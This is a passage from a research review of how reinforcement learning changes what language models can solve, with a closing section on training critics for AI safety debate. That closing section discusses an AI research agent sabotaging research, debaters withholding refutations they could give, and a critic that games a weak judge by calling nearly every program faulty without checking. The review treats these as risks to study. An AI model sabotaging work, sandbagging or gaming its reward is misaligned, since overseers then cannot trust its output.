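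They then applied GRPO to 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. The results depended on both the training problems and the test problems.

| Operations in the test problem | Starting model's pass@128 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Almost 100% | pass@1 rises, pass@128 does not, whatever the training range |
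| 11 to 14 | Above zero | pass@128 rises after training on 11 to 14 |
| 15 to 20 | Near zero | pass@128 rises after training on 11 to 14 |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues call problems with 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence", where problems are hard but not out of reach. Their rule is that training has to use problems in this range, but the gains extended beyond it to problems with up to 20 operations, almost none of which the starting model could solve.

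This helps explain why Yue and colleagues found no new solutions on standard mathematics tests. Given enough attempts, their starting model could already solve nearly all of MATH500, much as this one could already solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations. The explanation fits their Omni-MATH run less well, since the starting model left many of those problems unsolved and training still did not raise coverage.

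A gain in pass@128 also doesn't prove that the starting model lacked the solution. Zhang and colleagues describe such gains as true capability gains, but a training run that draws hundreds of thousands of samples could find and reward many solutions that 128 attempts would miss.

They therefore recommend training on problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves in several, and leaving out those it never solves. As the model improves, it will start to solve some of the excluded problems, which can then be added to the training set. The model would learn a solution that was too rare to sample at the start only after a series of easier ones had made it more likely.

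### Combining skills that the model already has

Training that makes each step of a refutation more likely helps little if the critic cannot combine the steps. Experiments on combining skills have given conflicting results.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a largely negative result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 1,000 problems covering two mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. In the test, it had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Both are multiples of x² + 1, which is the answer. Training did not improve the model's performance on these problems.

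The model had learned many of the separate skills well. On one geometry task, its accuracy rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But its accuracy on most combinations of skills rose by only a few points or not at all. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and those gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that the result of reinforcement learning depends on what the model practises. They invented 25 operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 first learned what each operation does by imitating its own correct solutions, written while it could see the definitions. After that, the prompts showed only the names.

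Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some models on single string operations and others on pairs, rewarding only the correct final string. A pair might delete repeated neighbouring letters and then remove vowels, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "ths". They tested the models on operations that had not appeared in reinforcement learning.

After practice on single operations, the model got about 90% of them right. It solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains, whereas it would have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three if combining operations added no difficulty. After practice on pairs but nothing longer, its accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four.

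These gains persisted with more sampling, unlike those in the April 2025 study. On chains of five operations, the model trained on both single operations and pairs led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On single operations and pairs, where the starting model already did well given enough attempts, the gap narrowed with more attempts, as usual. A benchmark that mixed easy and hard problems could have hidden the widening gap on the hard ones.

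Practice on pairs also changed the model's errors on chains of three. More than half of the starting model's responses ignored part of the chain, and over 35% misunderstood its structure. After practice, none ignored any part of the chain, and the most common error was applying one of the operations wrongly while following the chain correctly.

Imitating correct answers was less effective than reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples solutions and then learns to imitate the correct ones. With the same problems, this reached 15% on pairs and 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 machine-learning workshop paper, reports a similar contrast in a system of symbol-rewriting rules with known pretraining data, where imitation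 reinforced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid combinations of steps that the model could reuse.

### Longer solutions and differently shaped ones

A longer chain of steps of the same kind may be easier to learn than a new arrangement of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

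To test for new arrangements, they removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or any four-number extension of it. The smallest model still learned to use these forms correctly. The starting model could already write them, but even with 512 times the training budget, it very rarely did so on the puzzles that these forms solved. It mostly lacked the ability to tell when a form was useful.

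The arrangement of the steps affected how hard a solution was to learn. In the puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, the solution is 6/(1 − 3/4). A model writing this from left to right must write "6/" before it has calculated the divisor. Of the four-number expressions of this shape that the smallest model produced, 61% were correct, compared with 88% of those with two numbers on each side of the division. The difference was smaller in the largest model, at 80% compared with 91%.

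A critique can have the same structure if the critic first says that a step fails and only then looks for the reason. A critic that checks cases before judging the step might avoid some of this difficulty, although Park and colleagues tested only arithmetic puzzles and, less directly, formal proofs.

### When practice on longer chains failed

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Yuan and colleagues. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, replacing the eleven values with arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting value. They first trained the model on written solutions that worked forwards, backwards, or in a mixture of the two, and then trained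 it on longer problems with GRPO.

On problems with six to nine steps, the model that had seen both methods improved from 47% to 96%, largely by learning which method suited which problem. The model that had seen only backward solutions improved from 39% to 96% at recovering starting values, the task that method suits. When it had to compute results, it stayed at about 12%, compared with 9% for guessing among eleven symbols. Reinforcement learning never led it to the forward method, although that method only requires doing the steps in the order given.

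In a further experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave two models chains of problems in which each answer was needed for the next problem. One model's written examples included some two-part chains, and the other's included none. Both models then practised chains of three to five parts. The first improved substantially, while the second did not improve at all, even though it could solve the separate parts. The researchers write that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

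In a 2026 workshop paper, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand also reported a negative result. They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on writing programs that transform grids of numbers. The models learned to combine basic operations from the fine-tuning examples, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it to deeper combinations.

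### What differed between the experiments

Much of the disagreement disappears when the training problems are set side by side.

| Task | Composed examples added before reinforcement learning | Practised during reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical skills | None | Separate skills | Little or no gain on most combinations |
| String operations | None | Single operations | Almost no success on chains of three or more |
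| String operations | None | Pairs | Clear gains on chains of three and four |
| Arithmetic with eleven symbols | None | Chains of three to five | No gain |
| Arithmetic with eleven symbols | Chains of two | Chains of three to five | Substantial gain |

Yuan and colleagues point out that the mathematical result agrees with the string result for single operations. In both cases, training did not reward the model for combining skills. Two later papers support this explanation. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that adding two-part problems to reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practicing only the separate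 skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them.

For the bouncing-ball programs, however, practice on separate features did carry over to combinations. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that a program for two features can often join the code for each, whereas a combined mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning. *OMEGA* excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other.

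The disagreement between *Select and Improve* and the string experiments is harder to resolve, but they ran different tests. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning on chains of two parts, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started on chains of three to five, and did not report trying chains of two on the model that had seen no composed examples. That run would show whether that model needed written examples or only an easier first step.

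Lucky guesses may also have played a part. With only eleven possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 53% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of eight. So the second model's groups probably often contained rewarded responses, but many of those would have had worthless reasoning. A random guess at a string of letters almost never succeeds, so in the string experiments a reward was much better evidence that the model had followed the chain.

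The models also started with different knowledge. Llama 3.1 is more than five times as large as the model in *Select and Improve*, and Yuan and colleagues presented their chains as nested function calls, which are common in computer code. Llama 3.1 may therefore have had some idea of how to combine operations before the experiment, even though it had never seen these particular operations.

### Conditions for learning from almost no success

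In all these experiments, models that learned to solve problems they had almost always failed began by earning rewards for something they could already do. Some of these rewards came from partial credit, which Zhang and colleagues found could also help later in training. When they rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, the success rate on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5%. But their program could score the steps only because it had the dependency graph, just as the Manufactoria program had a full set of tests. And as the failure on PREPEND shows, a higher partial score does not always bring a model closer to a full solution.

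The other source was easier problems, which did not need anyone to judge incomplete work but did have to exercise the missing skill. Pairs of string operations and the REGEX puzzles did this, while single operations and COMPR puzzles did not. Word problems with 11 to 14 operations worked because the model solved them sometimes, but not always. The only way the studies offer to recognise a suitable easier problem, short of trying it, is to measure how often the model solves it.

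The starting model also had to have the component skills, though sometimes only weakly. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems of all lengths set in one kind of story, and on a small number of two-operation problems set in a second kind. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on both kinds equally. If the second kind had made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model did not learn to solve longer problems of that kind. If it had made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems of that kind with up to 20 operations.

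Yuan and colleagues tested the same condition with Countdown. Reinforcement learning on string operations, including pairs of operations, raised a model's accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, although the model had no reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. It had learned basic Countdown skills beforehand through fine-tuning. Another model with the same string training but without those skills failed completely.

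Even when a model has the component skills, it may not find a solution that needs an unfamiliar idea. *OMEGA* includes training problems in which a polynomial's roots are fractions that the model can find by testing a list of candidates. The test problems include x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, where that method fails but substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into a quadratic in t⁵. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on most sets of such problems remained near zero. The largest improvement was 10 points. Sun, Hu and colleagues read the responses and found that the model was still using familiar methods and succeeding on variants where those happened to work. On a set of matrix problems, training lowered accuracy by 30 points from the starting model's 70%.

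## Unlearned problems, teacher help and new proofs in 2026

In the controlled experiments, models learned a hard task only after earning some rewards for partial work or on easier problems. Two studies from 2026 look at what happens after the first rewards. In one, small models kept earning rewards on certain problems without improving. The other estimates how many successes a training run needs before the model adopts a rare action.

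### Problems that earn rewards and stay unsolved

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, used GRPO to train three small models on mathematics problems. They called a problem hard if the starting model solved it in fewer than 10% of its samples. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of samples when scores on separate validation problems stopped rising. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The table gives shares of the hard problems, and the rest changed group between runs.

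| Model | Learned | Rewarded but not learned | No reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable problems had too few successes to learn from. For each problem, they drew 32 responses and trained on exactly one correct and seven wrong ones, reusing an earlier correct response if the new batch had none. The model learned the learnable problems more slowly and still did not improve on the unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts per group, did not help either, nor did loosening the limits on how far each update could move the model.

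The researchers also tried imitation, fine-tuning the smallest model on 800 correct responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, 200 of them to unlearnable problems. The small model improved on the easy and learnable problems but still not on the unlearnable ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute the model's failure to learn some problems to flawed internal representations, citing the problems' gradients as evidence. A problem's gradient is the direction to move the weights to make its correct responses more likely. The gradients of easy problems largely agreed, but those of the unlearnable problems had little in common with one another or with the rest of the training data, so training on other problems did little to help the model learn them.

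Even close copies of a problem could have quite different gradients. One unlearnable problem asks for the positive integer x that satisfies x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². The left side equals (x² + 3x + 1)², so x is 18. GPT-5 wrote five variants, one of which only changes the letter and replaces 379 with 991. The set's gradient similarity with the original was just 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction. The model could learn variants and simpler subproblems without getting better at the originals, so choosing practice problems because they look similar may not help.

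Luck may explain part of the result. One problem was to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The model mistook the region for a flat square, gave its area as 256, multiplied by 1/8 without justification and got 32, which is correct. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind right answers lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap grew during training. If most of the rewarded responses were right by luck, the model had not sampled a real solution, and repeating those responses could not teach it one. The imitation test suggests that luck is not the whole explanation, because the larger model's solutions were probably sounder, although the researchers also selected those by their final answers.

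In the experiments, a reward was not always enough for these models to learn. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of RLVR, but the smallest model could not learn the problems by imitation either, so the obstacle may be the model rather than reinforcement learning. Whether a problem counts as unlearnable also depends on when training stops. With more steps, rewards on some problems labelled unlearnable rose sharply while validation scores fell, which may mean that the model was memorising answers.

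Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another 20 billion tokens, before reinforcement learning, made its gradients on hard problems more similar to those on other problems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning could then teach the model to solve the hard problems.

### How many successes a run needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world in which they could control how rare the right action was. A player has to open a locked chest with either a key or a hammer. In most games the key works 80% of the time. In a few, the lock has changed, so only the hammer works. If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

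π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k).

With ν at 5%, π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the key works with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers trained language models with 10.7 million parameters from scratch on 9 million written-out games. They varied how often the player in those games switched from the key to the hammer after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each. When the player switched in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the player switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Because the key usually works, training kept rewarding it,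 and the hammer's small initial probability fell by between a quarter and a half.

The expected number of successful groups in a run, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. A group was successful if at least one attempt switched and won. The researchers calculated the chance of this for each group and added the chances over all the groups in the run. When the total was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. At about 35, half did, and at about 80, nine in ten did.

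The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts here because a second win in the same group adds little. With 102,400 total attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. No run had learned the 1-in-232 switch before, but 15 of 20 learned it with four or eight times as many attempts. The formula had predicted 15.1.

Training therefore has to continue past the first success. In the invented debate run, a critic that refuted a flaw once in 10,000 tries waited 195 steps on average for its first success. If the threshold of 35 groups applied there, an even chance of learning the refutation would require about 6,800 steps. However, the threshold is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, while increasing the model's size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters had no detectable effect.

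The paper's title is too strong if it refers to specific actions. Each of the nine test rules paired an obstacle with its usual tool. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that training on the other rules had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. In most of the 210 runs, the model learned either none of the rules (138 runs) or all nine (53 runs).

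So training can greatly raise the probability of an action it never samples, provided related actions succeed often enough. This puzzle world makes that unusually easy because all 39 rules follow the same pattern. The researchers also looked at OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it could not yet play whole games reliably enough to be trained this way.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether more successes help. This is probably because every success in the puzzle world strengthens the same habit, while correct answers to the unlearnable mathematics problems change the weights in unrelated directions. The number of successes may predict learning only when those successes have something in common.

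### Teacher-written solutions near the limit

Problems that the starting model almost never solves give no useful reward, as Cai and colleagues explain in their analysis of zero-advantage groups. They built a training method around having a stronger model write solutions to such problems. Each round has three stages.

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times under each of three random seeds. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first right answer took. "Frontier" problems take 33 to 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems stay unsolved.
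2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, chosen close to the limit of what the model can solve. The prompt asks for a check halfway through and a brief look at a second approach. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but also enough that it can sometimes solve.

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

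The second average combines very different results. Ordinary RLVR lowered Llama 3.1's pass@256 on MATH500 by 18.2 points but raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 by 24.4 points. Without the Llama model, ordinary RLVR would have averaged a gain of 3.1 points. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the teacher-assisted method on two of the three tests. The averages also give each 30-problem AIME contest the same weight as the 500-problem MATH500, so a few contest problems can change them noticeably.

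The experiment by Cai and colleagues can't show how much of the gain came from the teacher, which they do not name. They compare only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full method. Ordinary RLVR lacked both the teacher and the careful choice of problems, so either could explain why the full method did better. To measure the teacher's contribution, they would have needed at least two more versions, one that learned from the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning and one that went through the same rounds without those solutions.

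Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially failed every attempt at 113 training problems, but after three rounds of training it could solve 77 of them. The teacher had written solutions to at most 60 of the 113, so at least 17 became solvable without a teacher's solution. Only nine problems went from solvable to unsolved, which suggests that chance accounts for a minority of the 77. Either reinforcement learning helped with the problems that had no teacher's solution, or the model learned something from the teacher that also applied to them.

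What the models learned may have been fairly superficial. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues had used to grade AIME solutions, initially scored only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8%. A strong reasoning model could score this low because of a limit on response length or a strict answer format. If so, some of the gain may come from solutions that showed the models how to finish and present an answer.

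Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of 538 test problems unsolved at the start became solvable. Some of these totals conflict with their own pass rates. For example, they count 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not solved at the start, but its pass@256 scores imply 53. The average gain is better supported than these counts, but its cause remains unclear.

### Proofs that no teacher had

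No teacher could have supplied the proofs that AI systems found in 2026, because nobody knew them. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in a plane grows only barely faster than n. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

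In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released many more results, produced by an internal model on a wide range of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, and that 78 of the results were counterexamples. One proof showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

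Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that the company's models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had long used to argue that fast algorithms for many problems do not exist.

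These problems were open, so the models cannot have memorised published solutions, which is always a worry with contest problems. The proofs therefore show that current AI systems can produce correct arguments that no one had written before. It is unclear what reinforcement learning contributed, because no one appears to have published how often the same model would have found these proofs before that training.

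The closest available measurement comes from OpenAI's tests of its models on the Erdős problem with different amounts of computing power. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that the internal model solved the problem only half the time, even with the largest token budget. This success rate was measured after training, and there is no rate from before training to compare it with.

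### Reinforcement learning, search and scale

Other factors could also explain the proofs, to a degree that varies by case. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars" to get the September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An effort that large can find a proof that a single attempt would almost always miss.

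A huge search was not always necessary. OpenAI describes the model that solved the Erdős problem as a general-purpose one, with no added system for searching proof strategies. The October 6 results used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues estimate at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. They conclude that OpenAI did not use thousands of agents for a typical result. But the proof about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure. A model can also try and discard many approaches in several million tokens, and OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, so outsiders mostly cannot count the failed approaches.

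Some problems may have needed little more than someone asking a model to solve them. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from a still unreleased model, including a proof that nonsofic groups (groups that finite permutations cannot approximate) exist. Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says two other models, Sol and Fable, then proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, already publicly available, disproved Erdős's conjecture when given a small hint. These cases show that a model can be capable of a result before anyone notices. However, all of these models had probably already gone through reinforcement learning, so the cases don't show what a starting model could do.

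The causes are hard to separate, as a calculation shows. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct choices in a row, and the starting model makes each one with probability 0.5. It would complete the proof about once in 10^15 attempts. If reinforcement learning raised each probability to 0.9, the trained model would succeed about once in 200 attempts. Researchers would never see the starting model write this proof, even though it already made each correct choice half the time.

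Search could have much the same effect without any training. If a program could check each choice and retry the wrong ones, the starting model would need only about 100 tries in total. A larger model might make each choice correctly 90% of the time from pretraining alone. The published proof would be the same whether it came from training, search or a larger model.

A laboratory could measure the effect of reinforcement learning by giving the model from before that training the same problems, prompts, tools and token budget. The proof checker Lean could verify the results, which would rule out lucky answers. If the earlier model failed the Erdős problem in all 100 attempts, its success probability would be below about 3%, compared with about 50% for the trained model at the largest budget. Reinforcement learning would then clearly have made a large difference.

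### What small models can say about large ones

The 2025 experiments do not set a limit for these systems, because most trained small models without tools, often for only a few hundred steps. A pass@k curve describes only one starting model after one kind of training. A solution that a small model samples once in a billion attempts might appear once in a hundred from a much larger model, and ordinary reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen it.

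More training can also change the result for the same model, as it did for the rare switch in the puzzle world. For a model that knows much more than Zhang and colleagues' small models, the problems at the edge of competence may be ones that mathematicians have not solved.

The new proofs are also consistent with the 2025 experiments. A very capable starting model might already produce some of these proofs at a low rate, and reinforcement learning might mainly make them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues concluded for smaller models. The relation between success probability, number of rollouts and waiting time holds for models of any size, but neither the starting success probabilities nor the number of training rollouts appears to be public for the systems that produced the 2026 proofs.

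## What carries over from solving problems to refuting arguments

Nearly all the experiments so far trained models to solve problems. A critic has to refute arguments instead, and any claim that debate training makes a system safe depends on the critic learning to do this. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, released in May 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what such a claim would require. They outline a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research.

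### The exploration requirement

One step of the safety case is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where switching to any other policy would not raise either debater's average reward by much. This condition is weaker than the perfect play in every debate that Irving and colleagues' theorem assumed, and a trained model might meet it.

A training curve that has levelled off does not by itself show that the critic has nothing left to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the proposer's arguments contain a flaw the critic never finds, and that the critic loses all of those debates. Learning to refute those arguments would raise its win rate by up to 5 percentage points. But if the critic never samples the refutations during training, the curve will level off anyway.

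Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters are not missing high rewards from unexplored strategies. A debater might also withhold a refutation it could give.

Nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees, though the safety case lists some early ideas. One is to sample many responses from a trusted model, pick the best, and use it to estimate a lower bound on what further training should be able to find. This is close to measuring pass@k, and it also misses refutations too rare to appear in the samples.

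Another idea is to freeze the proposer, train the critic further, and treat little or no fall in the proposer's reward as evidence that the critic was not missing much. This evidence is weak for rare refutations, because the extra training has to find them in the same way as the original training did. In the invented run used earlier, another 400 steps would have only a 2% chance of producing a refutation whose success probability is 1 in a million. The proposer's reward would most likely stay high, and the flaw would go unnoticed.

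Buhl and colleagues call the missing guarantees a major gap, and they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a local optimum. The gap is serious if critics learn as the models in the April 2025 study did, mostly by repeating what they could already write. But debate differs from those experiments in several ways, some of which help the critic.

### One flaw can be enough

A solver has to get every step right, while a critic may need to find only one step that is wrong. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It then completes about 1% of its attempts. If a critic picks one of the twenty steps at random and checks it correctly 80% of the time, it refutes a solution with a single false step in 4% of its attempts. (These numbers are invented too.)

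Real refutations can be very short. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that reads a programming problem and a proposed solution. If ARBITER predicts that the program is faulty, it tries to produce an input on which the program fails. One program it examined had passed every official test for a problem in the top division of an American programming contest. The task was to build a list of numbers that satisfied given minimums and maximums. The program used zero to mean that no minimum had been set, but zero is also a legal minimum. ARBITER's 14-byte input asks for a list of one number whose minimum is 0. The program reported that no such list exists, although a list containing just 0 is valid. Writing a correct program for the problem takes far more work than writing those 14 bytes.

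Finding a short refutation can still be hard. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, February 2025) tested whether models could find inputs that made 324 faulty programs from the contest site Codeforces fail. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 10% of them, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the underlying problems itself. Showing it a correct program as well raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%. The researchers had chosen programs that were hard to refute, favouring ones that had passed many tests and removing those that random inputs could break. The result therefore shows that refuting can be harder than solving, but not that it usually is.

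Models have improved a lot since then. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,046 programs that had passed all the standard tests on a Chinese programming site before another user found an input that broke them. None of the models they tested could break half of them in one attempt. Deng and colleagues report that by October, GPT-5.5 could break 77% in one attempt without running any code.

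Repeated sampling also greatly raised success rates, which could exceed 90% when Xu, Zhou and colleagues drew up to 20,000 attempts per program from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and up to 100 from Gemini 3 Pro. Given enough attempts, GPT-OSS-120B also found errors in more than 10% of 5,060 programs that had no known failing input. The researchers took more of these programs from problems where users had often found errors before, so the rate for ordinary programs is probably lower. Still, no one had reported these errors, and debate is meant to catch errors of this kind. If a critic can already write such a refutation once in a few thousand attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning can reward it.

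In mathematics, solving a problem and locating an error are related skills, but a model can have one without the other. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models are worse at finding the first error in a student's solution than at solving the problem, even when they can see a correct solution. Some of this gap arises because only the first error counts. In one case from *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), a model failed the test because the real counting error it found came after an earlier mistake, though a debate judge could accept that critique.

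The critic's advantage disappears if exposing the flaw takes a long derivation. In the twenty-step example, if the critic has to complete another twenty steps after picking the right step, its success probability falls from 4% to about 0.06%. In the extreme case, which debate researchers call an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the flaw with any feasible amount of computation, so more exploration would not help. Buhl and colleagues hope instead to use a different debate protocol, in which one debater breaks the argument into claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. Its designers want obfuscated arguments to lose even if nobody finds the flaw.

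### Learning from a judge when every critique fails

If a program checks the critiques and all eight in a group fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. A judge may score some of the eight higher than others. Suppose none of the eight critiques of the primes argument contains a refutation. The judge reads each critique eight times, and the critique's reward is the share of readings in which the judge sides with the critic. The scores in this example are invented.

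| Critique | Reward | Reward minus the mean | Advantage after dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.0625 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1875 | −1.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.3125 | +1.77 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.0625 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.1875 | −1.06 |
| 6 | 0.375 | +0.1875 | +1.06 |
| 7 | 0.25 | +0.0625 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.1875 | −1.06 |

The mean reward is 0.1875, and the third critique gets the largest advantage. If that critique is the confident remark about assuming finitely many primes, the update trains the critic to make the most persuasive spurious critique more often.

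Dividing by the standard deviation means that even small errors by the judge can strongly affect the critic's training. If every reward in the table were ten times smaller, the last column would barely change. A judge that only slightly overrated the third critique would therefore push the critic towards it about as strongly.

The same scores could also help. Suppose the third critique had proposed testing k = 6 and then multiplied incorrectly. It would still not be a refutation, but rewarding it would move the critic closer to one. The calculation is the same in both cases, so whether the update helps depends on what the judge finds persuasive.

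If the critic later writes "59 × 509" and the judge gives it a reward of 1, that critique will score higher than all the others in its group. But the refutation may have become rarer by then, just as the hammer became rarer in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world while the key kept earning rewards.

Deng and colleagues train ARBITER with partial rewards for finding faults in programs. When a program is faulty, ARBITER earns 0.05 for judging it faulty, 0.05 if its code for generating an input runs, 0.10 if the input is legal, 0.75 if the input breaks the program, and the last 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. The small rewards give the model something to learn from before it finds a failing input, and a program checks each of them.

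In a separate run, the model earned reward only for correctly calling the program faulty or sound. The training reward rose, but accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also stopped investigating, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could score well by calling nearly everything faulty. A critic whose judge rewards accusations without checking them could take the same shortcut.

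According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. Not every judge verifies them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic easily swayed a weakened judge, and almost all of its valid critiques caught copying mistakes.

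Exploring more widely can also turn up more persuasive spurious critiques, so it does not make up for a bad judge. Buhl and colleagues warn that exploration may not improve the outcome if the reward is poor. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that rewarding varied responses can help models discover unlikely behaviours, but leaves open how to do this without verifiable rewards while preventing models from exploiting the reward.

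### An opponent that keeps changing

The problem set in an RLVR run usually stays the same, but a critic's problems are the proposer's arguments, which change as the proposer learns.

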